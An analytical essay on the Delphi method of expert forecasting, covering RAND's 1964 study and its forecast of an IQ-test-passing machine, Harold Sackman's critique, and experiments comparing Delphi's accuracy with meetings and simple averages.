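# The Delphi Method in AI Forecasting: Procedure, Critics and Accuracy

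## How the Delphi method works, and RAND's 1964 forecast of machine intelligence

The Delphi method is a way to get a forecast or an estimate from a group of experts without having them meet. An organiser sends the panel members the same questionnaire, collects their answers, and sends back a summary without names. The panellists then answer again, knowing roughly what the others think. Each pass of the questionnaire through the panel is called a round, and the organiser may run several. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed the method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that worked largely for the US Air Force. Machine intelligence was among its earliest subjects. In 1963 and 1964, RAND asked a panel when various kinds of automation would arrive, including a machine that could pass an IQ test.

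An organiser can measure immediately whether a panel agrees, but agreement does not show that the panel is right, and nobody can check a long-range forecast for decades. The 1964 forecasts are now old enough to check.

### The trouble with meetings

In the early 1960s, governments were planning schools, cities and weapons ten to fifty years ahead, with no theory for predicting what those decades would hold. Gordon and Helmer (1964) argued in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* that planners would rely on intuition anyway, so they might as well collect it systematically and from people who knew the subject.

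The usual way to get a joint opinion from experts was a meeting. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, complained that a round-table discussion tends to end in a compromise, often for bad reasons: the member with the biggest reputation or the loudest voice persuades the others, people are reluctant to drop an opinion they have stated in public, and once a majority forms, the rest go along with it. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, added another reason, the desire for the group's approval.

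*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) defines the method by three features: anonymity, controlled feedback over several rounds, and a statistical group answer. Anonymity means the organiser never tells the group who gave which answer. A senior figure's estimate then carries no more weight than anyone else's, and a panellist can drop a bad estimate without anybody noticing.

Controlled feedback means that the organiser decides what panellists learn between rounds. Panellists usually see the median, which has half the answers on either side of it, and the quartile range, which holds the middle half. They may also see a selection of rationales, the reasons panellists wrote for their estimates. In *Delphi*, Dalkey justified this filter as a way to cut noise.

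The group's answer is a statistic, normally the median of the final-round answers. Panelists do not have to sign a joint statement, which reduces the pressure to conform, and Dalkey considered it normal for opinions to still differ at the end.

Brown walked through the procedure with a simplified question from the 1964 study, the size of the world's population in 2000:

1. Each panellist gives an estimate and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4.
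2. The organiser reports the median and quartile range. Panellists revise if they wish and give their reasons, such as better birth control for a low figure or medical advances for a high one.
3. The organiser reports the new median and range with a summary of the reasons, and panellists say which arguments they find unconvincing.
4. The organiser passes on those counter-arguments, and panellists give a final estimate. The median of these is the group's answer.

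The version taught today is similar. *The Delphi method*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, describes a process in which a facilitator assembles the panel, collects forecasts with justifications, and compiles them as feedback.

In Helmer's version, a panellist whose revised answer still fell outside the quartile range had to say why. Helmer acknowledged that people without strong convictions moved towards the median, while those who thought they had a good argument stayed where they were. This is a sensible filter if the panellists with stronger convictions also know more, but otherwise the panel may converge simply because defending an unusual answer takes more work than giving it up. Gordon and Helmer conceded that the feedback exerts a "milder form of anonymous social pressure".

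### The first experiment

RAND first tried the method on a question about atomic bombing. Brown dates the experiment to about ten years before its release in 1962, and *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) is the published account. Seven experts chose the best set of American industrial targets for a Soviet attack and estimated how many bombs would cut munitions output by a stated amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer.

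The experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, with interviews after the first and third. Their first estimates ran from 50 bombs to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. The ratio of highest to lowest therefore fell from a hundred to one to a little over two to one, though Brown puts the final ratio at about three to one. Brown also recorded that the experts' target lists had nothing in common except the steel industry, so their estimates had converged while they still disagreed about what the bombs should hit. Nobody had a correct answer to check the estimates against.

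### The 1964 study

Helmer and Theodore Gordon, a RAND consultant, then used the method to forecast the next fifty years. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five of the 82 were RAND staff and another seven were RAND consultants, so just over half came from the organisation running the study. The 40 outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor and the mathematician Richard Hamming. Engineers and physical scientists were the largest professional groups.

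Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. The organisers got back 348, an average of 14.5 per panel per round.

Gordon and Helmer described the science panel's rounds in the most detail. The first questionnaire asked panellists to name inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The organisers reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second round, panellists spread their probability for each item over a series of time intervals. From these answers, the organisers calculated the year by which each panellist thought the event had a 50 per cent chance of having happened. The medians and quartiles in the study are calculated from these years.

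The organisers judged that the panel agreed well enough on ten of the 49 items, and in the third round they announced this agreement and invited objections. They picked 17 of the other 39 items that they thought worth pursuing and asked panellists with outlying dates for their reasons. The fourth questionnaire gave the majority view on the items still open and the minority's reasons for disagreeing.

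The researchers also rewrote questions between rounds. An early item referred to the popular use of personality control drugs. By the last round it specified widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, other than alcohol, to produce specific changes in personality. Over three rounds of estimates, the median moved from 2050 to 2000 to 1983. This 67-year shift within a few months seems to reflect the change in the question more than new arguments.

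### One item through the rounds: the IQ machine

The automation panel's item on machine intelligence had the same history. In the second questionnaire, it concerned computing machines becoming the "most significant" intelligence on earth. Because that is a question about the place of machines in the world, two experts with identical views on computing could easily give different dates.

For the third questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer replaced it with a test, asking when a machine would be available that could comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the fourth, they kept the test but added in brackets that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly accompanied by diagrams. The median was then 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000, so the quartile range had shrunk from 40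 years to 16.

Helmer later made this item his standard example of Delphi. In his 1967 account, the panel considers the IQ question from the start, sees the summaries and the reasons, and narrows its range, "presumably influenced by convincing arguments". He left out the rewording, which could by itself explain some of the change. It required a machine only to produce the right answers, not to understand them, and such a machine may well come sooner.

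The panel also changed between rounds. Ten people answered the automation questionnaire in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. Gordon and Helmer's participation figures imply a panel of 26 over the whole study, including volunteers from other panels. Four of the 26 answered all four questionnaires, and 11 answered only one. At least four of the fourth-round respondents, whose answers produced the final median, had not answered the third round, so part of the narrowing may come from new arrivals rather than from anyone changing their mind.

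Asking people to think again may be enough to make their answers converge, even when the wording and the panel stay the same. Brown described a small 1964 RAND experiment in which a control group's answers converged in the second round without feedback. The IQ item therefore cannot show what the feedback contributed.

### How far the panels converged

Across all the repeated questions, Gordon and Helmer found that the final quartile range was typically about five-eighths of the original. The ratios for the science, weapons and space panels were close to that, at 0.60, 0.61 and 0.63, while the automation panel converged least, at 0.73. The IQ item's ratio from the third round to the fourth was 0.4, so the example Helmer chose for later readers narrowed far more than was usual for its panel.

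The five-eighths figure also leaves out questions that the organisers dropped after the first answers varied widely. Gordon and Helmer said they could not guess whether those answers would have converged. Answers to some of the questions they kept still varied widely. The automation panel gave a median date of 2010 for a direct link between a human brain and a computer that would extend a person's intelligence, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600. The science panel's median was 2020, and its upper quartile was "never".

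For events with medians up to about 2000, the quartile range was on average as long as the time from 1964 to the median, and the median fell a third of the way along it. A median *x* years ahead therefore implies a range from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years ahead. A median of 2000 gives 1988 to 2024, and a median of 1990, as for the IQ machine, gives roughly 1981 to 2007. The panel's final range for the IQ machine was much narrower, 1984 to 2000, which made the forecast unusually confident by the study's own standard.

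### What Gordon and Helmer thought was wrong with it

Gordon and Helmer criticized their own work over several pages. They admitted that panel membership fluctuated too much and suggested contracts to keep people to the end. They thought two months between rounds was too long, because they lost participants and opinions could shift just because time had passed. They also regretted having no panel on international relations.

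Their most damaging admission was that many of the questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous. Some asked for a specific date for something that could only come about gradually. One respondent had complained that people who agreed on every point of technology and politics might still give dates at opposite ends of the range because they read the question differently. People can also agree on a date while having different events in mind. Harold Sackman, a RAND researcher, later used items from the study in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which argued for replacing the method altogether.

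Gordon and Helmer were also uneasy about the respondents' competence. Each panel's questions covered a wide field, so guesses diluted the answers of people who knew a topic well, and the volunteers from other panels made this slightly worse. As a remedy, they preferred to have respondents rate their own competence on each question, but they did not know how to compare one person's rating with another's.

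Another objection was that the median hides the opinion of a lone dissenter who turns out to be right. Gordon and Helmer thought this was unfair to the method, which invites dissenters to make their case to the whole panel. But they thought it was partly true of their own study, because they had not pressed dissenters hard enough for their reasons or given the panel a proper chance to criticise those reasons.

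One panellist had objected that publishing a forecast might change the outcome, which would make an honest forecast circular. Gordon and Helmer answered mathematically. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event after someone announces its probability as *x*. If announcements make no difference, *f* is flat. If they are self-fulfilling, *f* rises with *x*, and if they are self-defeating, it falls. In each case the curve crosses the line *f*(*x*) = *x*, and a forecaster who announces the value of *x* at the crossing will have announced the correct probability. A rising curve may cross more than once, so there can be several such values. This resolves the circularity, but it doesn't stop a panellist from shading an answer in the hope of influencing events, and Gordon and Helmer accepted that this temptation was real.

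They judged that nothing in the experiment discredited the method in principle, and that most of the faults would be at least as bad in a committee. They may have been right, but they had no committee to compare with. The panels had also answered questions that could not be checked for decades. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reported RAND's next experiments, which used questions with known answers.

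### What happened

*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a RAND retrospective, counted automatic translation among the successes. Machine translation now exists, but Gordon and Helmer included it in their picture of the world of 1984, and the automation panel's version of the item required correct grammar. Crude programs, such as the US Air Force's Russian–English system, were in use by then, so the panel was right if the grammar requirement is read loosely. Machine translation with dependable grammar came only with neural networks in the 2010s, which makes the forecast thirty years early on a strict reading.

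The median forecast for "widespread use" of automatic decision-making by management, in industrial and national planning, was 1979, with quartiles of 1977 and 1997. Companies were using computers to schedule production and control stock well before 1979, but managers have continued to make decisions since. Nobody can score the forecast because the item does not define what share of decisions a machine must make, or whether a manager approving a computer's recommendation counts.

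The panel was much clearer about international agreements that would guarantee the world's population certain economic minimums, paid for by automated production. Its median date was 2024, with quartiles of 2018 and 2100. Bauman noted in 2020 that a few countries had experimented with basic incomes but that no worldwide scheme existed. There is still none, so the median date has passed without such agreements, though the upper quartile is another seven decades away.

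The panel's median forecast for a machine that could take an IQ test was 1990, which was decades too early. No machine available in 1990 or 2000 could answer an unfamiliar printed intelligence test. Gordon and Helmer found that the year by which panellists felt 90 per cent sure of an event was typically 1.8 times as far off as the year by which they felt 50 per cent sure. Applied to the 1990 median, that ratio gives about 2011, which was also too early. Language models that could read English questions and diagrams arrived in the 2020s, and by 2026 the best of them could solve problems far harder than those in an IQ test.

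It is harder to say exactly when the forecast came true. The item doesn't specify a test, and tests become unreliable at scores as rare as 150, which about one person in 2,300 reaches on the usual scale. It also doesn't specify whether a machine qualifies if its training data included the test questions. Such a machine would seem to qualify, because the definition of "comprehend" covers only the answers. A date of 2023 or 2024 falls within the quartile range from the third questionnaire, which ran to 2025, but well outside the range from the fourth, which ended at 2000. The median also moved further from those years between the two questionnaires, from 1995 to 1990.

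## Harold Sackman's case against Delphi, premise by premise

By the early 1970s, companies, governments and universities had run hundreds of Delphi studies, but hardly anyone had published a serious critique of the method. Sackman wrote one at RAND with Air Force funding, and a commercial publisher released it as a book, *Delphi Critique*, in 1975. He recommended that institutions, companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its principles and methods. In the meantime, he wanted them to hire social scientists trained in psychological measurement to design proper questionnaires. He still accepted Delphi as an informal way to produce ideas.

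Sackman examined about 150 studies out of several hundred. He acknowledged that he had not systematically compared Delphi with rivals such as simulation, scenarios or trend extrapolation, which he thought would take a project ten times the size. He concentrated on the method and reasoned from it to its applications, using examples. He therefore described the unreliability of most Delphi results as "suggested, but not proven".

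Sackman first judged Delphi by the American Psychological Association's 1966 standards for tests, which require a test's publisher to report who was in the sample, how large the errors are and whether repeating the test gives similar results. Delphi studies failed on nearly every count. He answered the objection that a forecast is not a psychological test by arguing that sampling and reliability matter in any research on people. He was right, but a badly sampled panel can still make a correct forecast, so he needed to attack the method's own assumptions to show that Delphi forecasts deserved no trust. He collected about 200 criticisms and grouped them under ten questions, but most of his argument rests on five premises.

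### Experts add little

OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, traced the case for expert panels to Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. They held that experts have extensive background knowledge that they cannot fully put into words but can apply to a particular case. If so, experts should forecast better than other people, and Sackman looked for evidence that they do.

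Some of Sackman's main evidence came from a 1950 study by Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick, which had helped to inspire Delphi. They gave 26 people, from senior professionals to laymen, a questionnaire on 152 social and technological events and a test of general knowledge. On short-term predictions, the better-informed half scored 56 per cent and the other half 50 per cent. Sackman pointed out that the gap was not statistically significant and concluded that expertise made at most a trivial difference.

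The study was too small to support that. Even if all 152 questions counted towards the scores, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from minus 5 to plus 17 points, which is compatible with either no advantage or a large one for the better informed.

In a two-round Delphi on home communication services, Michael Bedford of Bell Canada found "remarkably few differences" between 25 housewives and 26 experts in fields such as communications and consumer behaviour. Gordon Welty, whose work OBrien reviewed, put questions about technology's effect on American values to 192 engineering students and later to 43 sociology students. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of 58 senior scientists and science administrators. But nobody knew the right answers in either case, so the groups may have agreed because the laypeople knew as much as the experts, or because the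 experts were guessing too.

The same problem affects an exercise Sackman ran with his graduate students. Over several years, he asked classes of about a dozen to rank the automation items from RAND's 1964 study by expected order of arrival. The median correlation between a student's ranking and the experts' was about 0.70, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. A rank correlation measures only order, so a student who placed every event forty years later than the experts did would still score 1. The experts' dates were also a poor standard, since their median for the IQ machine was decades too early. Sackman acknowledged that the students had answered some six years after the experts and under loose classroom conditions. He did not claim that the findings were valid and offered them only to illustrate a hypothesis.

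Where correct answers existed, experts tended to do slightly better. Victor Zarnowitz examined eight sets of expert forecasts of US gross national product from 1953 to 1963 and found an average error of $10 billion. Assuming that the previous year's increase would repeat gave an average error of $12 billion. Sackman called these effectively the same, although the second error is a fifth larger. In Campbell's 1966 experiment on economic forecasting, the more experienced group was more accurate in 20 comparisons and less accurate in 10, with two ties. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

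O'Brien also found one clear exception to the pattern of similar answers. When Paul Nutt had expert and consumer groups draw up health plans, the experts' plans were of considerably higher quality, though the consumers' were more innovative. Sackman could fairly say that Delphi organisers had not shown how much their experts contributed. But he went too far in concluding that experts and non-experts "consistently give indistinguishable responses" on social questions, at least if he meant that they forecast equally well.

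### Agreement comes from group suggestion

Sackman thought Delphi panels converged because the organiser had in effect told them the correct answer. Panellists knew that the final results would present the group median as the best estimate, so a panellist who saw the median between rounds had an obvious figure to move towards.

His model was an experiment that the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. A fixed point of light in a completely dark room appears to drift, because the eye has nothing to compare it with. Sherif asked people to estimate how far it moved, first alone and then over three sessions in groups of two or three, where they heard each other's estimates. Their estimates differed widely at first but converged on a group norm by the last session. Because the light had not moved, the agreement could not have come from learning the truth. Sherif could also shift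 the estimates by suggesting that they were too low.

Delphi panellists can still be swayed by suggestion, even though they answer privately and Sherif's subjects heard each other's answers in person. OBrien cited three studies in which the organisers gave Delphi panellists fictitious first-round results, and the average second-round answer moved towards those results.

Sackman also used a large study by Douglas McGregor, who in the mid-1930s asked people to predict the next year's membership of the American Communist Party. One group of 246 answered twice, first with no information and then after seeing past membership figures that McGregor had multiplied by five. Another group of 376 answered after seeing the correct figures.

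| What respondents had seen | Middle half of predictions | Predicted 30,000–40,000 | Predicted 50,000 or less | Predicted 1,000,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No figures | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 5% | 21% | 30% |
| Correct past figures | 33,000 to 38,000 | 83% | 97% | 0% |
| Figures five times too large | 160,000 to 180,000 | 0.8% | 2% | 0% |

Sackman compared the false figures to the feedback in a second Delphi round and concluded that an organiser can easily manipulate a group. The comparison is loose, because McGregor's respondents thought they were seeing membership records, which are much better evidence than other people's guesses, so it was sensible to use them. The false figures improved the estimates of the 30 per cent who had started at a million or more. They did most harm to the people who had started near the truth, since the share answering 50,000 or less fell from 21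 per cent to 2 per cent.

Moving towards other people's opinions can be sensible too. Suppose 15 panellists make independent estimates, and their errors are typically the same size and as likely to be too high as too low. The typical error of their average is then 1/√15 of an individual's, or about a quarter, so a panellist who adopts the average can expect a better estimate. But if all 15 adopt it, the spread disappears and the average doesn't change, so the group's forecast is no better than it was after the first round. If the panellists share a mistaken assumption, the average contains that mistake, and the convergence makes the forecast look more certain.

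Learning and conformity would move people's answers in the same direction, so neither Sherif's experiment nor the fictitious feedback can tell them apart. Researchers need questions with known answers to see whether the people furthest from the truth are the ones who change their answers.

Sackman's statistical objection is stronger, and it holds whether panellists conform or learn. First-round answers are independent of each other, but later answers are not, because everyone has seen the same summary. The usual formulas for the error of a median assume independence, so they don't apply directly to a final round. Sackman also wanted organisers to consider publishing the full first-round spread. In a 1971 study by Paul Baran, for example, first-round estimates of the average value of a home financial transaction ran from one cent to $100. Readers who see only a final quartile range can't tell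 that the panel began so far apart.

### Vague questions and hasty answers

Sackman thought Delphi questions worked much like a Rorschach test, in which a psychologist asks people what they see in inkblots. Many people see a butterfly, but their agreement isn't evidence that the blot depicts one. Sackman thought Delphi questions were so vague that the answers revealed panellists' hopes and stereotypes, and that a popular answer was no more likely to be true.

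He illustrated this with an invented question about when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace. A panellist thinking of printed books could answer the sixteenth century. The answer could also be the late nineteenth century for the telephone, the 1920s for radio or the 1950s for television. A panellist thinking of interactive computer services in the home might say the 1980s, and one who took "commonplace" to mean throughout the industrialised world might say the twenty-first century. Sackman admitted that the example was deliberately extreme, but the 1964 study's "widespread use" of automatic decision-making is ambiguous in a similar way.

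He also timed himself as a panellist. Bell Canada sent him a 207-item questionnaire and told him it should take no more than an hour. He finished in 65 minutes and told the organiser he had no confidence in his answers. He had averaged 19 seconds per question, which seems too little time to weigh the prospects of a new technology. In two other Delphi studies he had averaged one minute and two minutes per item. The slower one took almost three hours, the most time he was willing to give, because he commented on many of his answers. He said his timings might not be representative.

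Both complaints concern how organisers draft questionnaires. An organiser can ask ten questions instead of 207 and define each event in a paragraph instead of a phrase. Sackman argued that Delphi's typical one-sentence items were too short for the necessary detail, but his definition of conventional Delphi doesn't limit an item's length. By contrast, he praised two technical forecasts from the 1960s, one on communication satellites and one on long-endurance aircraft, that included their assumptions and the current state of the technology. A Delphi organiser could send a panel the same material with the first questionnaire.

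Rounds can help with vagueness, because panellists' comments show the organiser where they have read a question differently. Gordon and Helmer used comments this way when they replaced "most significant" intelligence with an IQ test. But, as Sackman pointed out, answers to a reworded question are not comparable with the earlier ones. An organiser who wants both clear questions and a meaningful measure of convergence has to test the wording before the first round, or restart the measurement after changing it.

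### Anonymity removes accountability

According to Sackman, a Delphi study lets everybody avoid blame for a bad forecast. The organiser can claim to have only reported what the experts think, the panellists can blame each other, and the client can claim to have followed the best advice available. He argued that this also made it easy for people with an interest in the result to dominate a panel.

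His most serious example came from a 1973 article in *The New Yorker*. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little was using Delphi to help the US government set a safety limit for asbestos fibres in workplace air. The article reported that all but one member of the health panel had taken consulting fees or research support from the asbestos industry. The other member, the physician Irving Selikoff, asked why anyone was guessing about the biological effects when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already shown them.

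This fault came from the choice of panellists and had little to do with anonymous answers. Organisers can publish panellists' names and financial interests while concealing who gave which answer. They can also keep a private record of each person's forecasts and score them later. Sackman himself accepted that a study could describe its panellists statistically without breaking its promise of anonymity.

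Direct evidence that anonymity protects dissenters is limited. OBrien counted 19 studies from 1936 to 1974 that compared anonymous with signed questionnaires. Thirteen found no difference in the answers, and most of the other six found differences of little practical importance. Anonymity may therefore do less to free dissenters than Delphi's supporters believed, and less to encourage carelessness than Sackman feared. But these studies covered questionnaires in general, and a junior researcher who disagrees with a laboratory director in front of colleagues takes a much bigger risk than someone who signs a survey form.

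Sackman preferred open argument between opposing groups. He pointed to a technique that Bedford devised after becoming dissatisfied with Delphi, in which contrasting teams of experts respond to each other's reasoning without seeing any statistics. This might well expose weak arguments better than a median does, but it also brings back some of the pressures that led RAND to separate its experts, at least if the teams know who is speaking. Sackman's premise is a good reason for organisers to disclose who is on a panel and who pays them, but not to reveal each panellist's answers to the others.

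### Most forecasts cannot be checked

Sackman contrasted forecasts that anyone can check, such as when people will first land on the Moon, with forecasts of events that have no observable date, such as the widespread use of robot services. Some Delphi researchers proposed asking experts later whether forecasts of the second kind had come true. Sackman dismissed this as "opinion validated by opinion", since it would measure only whether experts agreed with one another over time.

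Sackman wrote that accuracy cannot be measured for most Delphi items, and that even asking for proof or disproof gives the method too much credit. Yet he also judged that most Delphi results were probably invalid, and cited failures as evidence. In one, seven panellists forecasting the 1952 US presidential election converged after four rounds on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower. From this and a few other short-range cases, Sackman inferred that longer-range forecasts would be worse.

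These positions do not fit together well. If an item is so vague that no event could settle it, the forecast is useless, but it isn't inaccurate. A wrong election forecast shows that Delphi can fail on a clear question, but it isn't evidence about the accuracy of answers to unclear ones. Sackman could consistently say that nobody had validated Delphi's long-range forecasts, and his formal recommendation requires only that claim.

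Sackman could also call Delphi forecasts unreliable without knowing the outcomes, because two panels that give different dates cannot both be right. In one study, two groups of experts forecast the same 55 items, and for events expected before 1990 the differences between their medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Joseph Martino, a leading advocate of Delphi, considered this highly consistent. Sackman replied that it left an uncertainty of about seven years either way, which was too much for events expected within twenty years. But his figure describes the gap between two panels. If both panels had independent errors of the same size, the standard deviation for one panel is 3.54/√2, or 2.5 years, and two standard deviations is about five years either way. That is still a wide margin, and it leaves out any error the two panels shared.

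Later checks gave conflicting results. In *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, Helmer (1977) cited Robert Ament's review of earlier Delphi forecasts, in which about 60 per cent of the events given a 60 per cent probability had happened by the time of the review. Helmer did not say how many events there were or who decided that they had happened. Such a match is also limited evidence of forecasting skill. If 60 per cent of all the events on a list are going to happen, a forecaster can achieve it by giving each a 60 per cent probability, without knowing which are more likely.

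*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes the kind of exercise Sackman had rejected. The researchers asked participants in a 1969 Delphi to judge their own predictions. The forecasts turned out to be too optimistic, and many participants were thoroughly disillusioned with the project. This evidence consists of experts' opinions about their own opinions, but experts have a motive to judge their own forecasts kindly, so their admission of failure is more believable than a claim of success would have been.

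Independent judges can do better if the organiser has written down in advance what will count as the event, because they then apply a rule to public facts and others can check their work. Sackman's premise is a sound objection to forecasts without such a rule, including many from 1964, but it doesn't apply to every forecast a Delphi panel could make.

### The replies, and the missing comparison

In 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to replies to Sackman, with Joseph Coates among Delphi's defenders. Helmer, quoted by OBrien, called Sackman's critique a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception. But he admitted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified, and he called for more research into ways of collecting expert judgement. Brian Twiss, another writer on forecasting, thought Sackman's conclusions lacked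 empirical support but gained some credence from RAND's decision to publish them.

Other supporters changed what they claimed for Delphi. In *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications*, Harold Linstone and Murray Turoff (1975) described it as a way of structuring group communication and called it "more of an art than a science". The list of pitfalls at the end of their book includes illusory expertise, sloppy execution and overselling, all of which Sackman had complained about. Defining Delphi as structured communication weakens his demand that it meet the standards for a psychological test, but it also gives a client less reason to treat the final median as a forecast, because a discussion can help its participants without producing an accurate number.

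In *Problems in futures research* (1977), Helmer argued that research on the future has to rely on expert judgement. He had already argued in 1964 that planners without forecasts would fall back on their own intuition, so he still thought a forecast was worth having if it improved their plans even slightly.

Sackman had no answer to this, because he had not compared Delphi with the alternatives. The questionnaires he recommended would measure expert opinion more carefully, with better samples and known margins of error. But if opinions about the future are not predictions, as he insisted, a well-designed survey of opinions does not produce predictions either. His objections to unexamined expertise, vague items and misleading agreement would justify much stricter rules for Delphi studies, but to justify replacing Delphi he also needed evidence that another method forecasts better on questions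 whose answers people can check.

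## Whether Delphi improves accuracy, and how it compares with markets and tournaments

Researchers have compared Delphi with its rivals on checkable questions since the 1960s, mostly using students as panellists. A short piece of arithmetic shows how much feedback can achieve. For any set of numerical answers,

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the answers.

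The variance measures the spread of the forecasts as their average squared distance from the mean. Suppose an event will happen in 2030, and three panellists say 2026, 2034 and 2060. Their mean is 2040, which is ten years late, so its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 16, 16 and 900, which average 310.67. Subtracting the variance, 210.67, from that average leaves 100, the squared error of the mean.

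If all three move halfway to the mean, they answer 2033, 2037 and 2050. The average individual squared error falls to 152.67, but the variance falls by the same amount, to 52.67. The mean is still 2040 and its squared error is still 100, although the panel looks much more certain. If instead only the outlier moves, from 2060 to 2039, the mean falls to 2033 and its squared error to 9. Convergence therefore improves the mean only if the moves don't cancel out, which usually requires the less accurate panellists to move more than the others.

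The median, which Delphi organisers normally report, starts at 2034. It stays there if only the outlier moves, or if everyone moves halfway towards the median. If everyone moves halfway towards the mean, the median rises to 2037, further from the truth. The median doesn't depend on how far out an outlier is, so feedback that only moves an outlier closer to the group can't improve it. It changes only if a forecaster in the middle moves or another crosses to the other side of it.

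### Do the right people move?

In 1968, Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND paid students, mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students answered, saw their group's median and quartiles, and answered again. The group median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and did not change on 80.

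Dalkey divided the students into "holdouts", who kept their first answer to a question, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts tended to be more accurate to begin with, so when the swingers moved towards the group, its average generally moved towards the truth. But the holdouts also tended to start near the median, and may have kept their answers only because the feedback gave them no reason to change. Dalkey therefore compared students who had started equally far from the median. Those further from the truth moved more, which conformity alone would not explain, but this effect was much weaker than the tendency to move towards the median.

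Asking people to answer again without feedback did not produce the same gain. In two experiments, students answered a second time, after a day in one and after half an hour in the other. Over the 40 questions, the median answer became more accurate on 13 and less accurate on 16. This suggests that feedback contributed to the gain, though the samples were small.

For *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) asked 151 students to forecast demographic, economic and political figures one to six months ahead, because almanac questions, unlike forecasts, already have answers. Between the first and second rounds, the eight groups' medians improved in 45 cases, got worse in 14 and stayed the same in 69. Changes were more likely to be improvements than they had been with almanac questions.

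The improvements were small. Dalkey and Brown measured error as the absolute natural logarithm of the median divided by the true answer, so an error of 1 means the median was about 2.7 times too large or too small. In the forecasting groups that gave single estimates, the average error fell from 1.00 to 0.96, or from a factor of about 2.7 to one of 2.6. Feedback reduced the error by a similar 4 to 5 per cent in comparable almanac experiments. Students who received feedback alone learned only what their equally uninformed colleagues thought. When the researchers gave other groups an additional hard fact about the question between rounds, the error fell from 1.28 to 0.81, a reduction of more than a third.

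The spread shrank far more than the error did. On 29 of the 32 forecasting questions that the researchers could score, the error grew relative to the standard deviation, typically by a factor of 1.8. Dalkey and Brown called this "overconvergence". A reader who takes the final spread as a margin of error will therefore be overconfident, even when the second round has improved the forecast.

The first-round spread is more informative. Its correlation with the group's error was 0.39 for almanac questions and 0.63 for forecasts, so panels that agreed before seeing any feedback tended to be closer to the truth. This supports Sackman's request that organisers publish the first-round answers. Dalkey also found that a group's average self-rating of competence on a question helped predict its accuracy, but selecting the members with the highest ratings did not produce a better subgroup.

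### Do reasons help?

Delphi's supporters would expect rationales to improve accuracy more than the median alone, because a panellist can learn from them why an answer is wrong. Dalkey tested this by asking students whose answers fell outside the interquartile range for their reasons, then showing the group a summary before the third round. The group's answers improved no more than those of a control group that saw only the statistics.

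That result is weaker evidence against rationales than it looks, because students guessing at almanac figures had little specialised knowledge to share. Dalkey himself warned that hard information might work differently from more opinions. For example, an engineer who knows that a component has failed its tests can give a panel information it couldn't get from the median.

Rowe, Wright and Bolger made a broader version of this objection in *Delphi: A reevaluation of research and theory* (1991). They argued that laboratory studies often differed from the original idea of Delphi, especially in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they received. They also thought the usual feedback contained too little information. It might reduce the harm a group can do to its members' judgement, but it also kept members from building on each other's knowledge. If so, sending panellists only medians and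 quartiles defeats most of the purpose of consulting a group of experts.

### Delphi against averages and meetings

The simplest alternative to Delphi is to average the answers to a single-round survey. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi beat such an average in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. If the methods were equally good, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about once in 80 times. But the count gives small and large studies the same weight, and it doesn't show how much accuracy Delphi added.

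Delphi is harder to compare with meetings because meetings vary so much. Rowe and Wright counted five studies in favour of Delphi, one against and two ties. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (2010), Graefe and Armstrong removed two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, leaving three in favour, one against and two ties. They also cited a 1991 review by Woudenberg, which found only a slight advantage for Delphi over unstructured discussion. With so few studies, the three-to-one result could easily be due to chance.

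Individual experiments have produced conflicting results. In Campbell's 1966 study, graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. According to Dalkey, the Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 and the groups that could talk freely on two. Sackman objected that Campbell had given the discussion groups no leader, allotted a fixed time to each indicator and required members to state individual estimates. An elected chairman might have changed the result. Sackman also pointed out that the indicators were only partly independent, so the 13-to-2 result is weaker evidence than it appears.

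Both objections are fair, although Sackman had no evidence that a chairman would have reversed the result. He could point to a 1970 experiment by Farquhar, in which people estimating a complex software task did substantially better face to face than through Delphi. Conversation may help with software estimates because people can ask each other what a piece of work involves, whereas forecasters of economic indicators can each consult published histories alone.

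Campbell later brought his groups together to discuss four or five of the indicators. Discussion made the Delphi groups' answers worse in seven of nine cases and improved the other groups' answers in six of nine. Dalkey took this as evidence against meetings, but the Delphi groups had started with better forecasts and so had more room to get worse. Dalkey's own data showed that further changes tended to make an already very accurate group less accurate.

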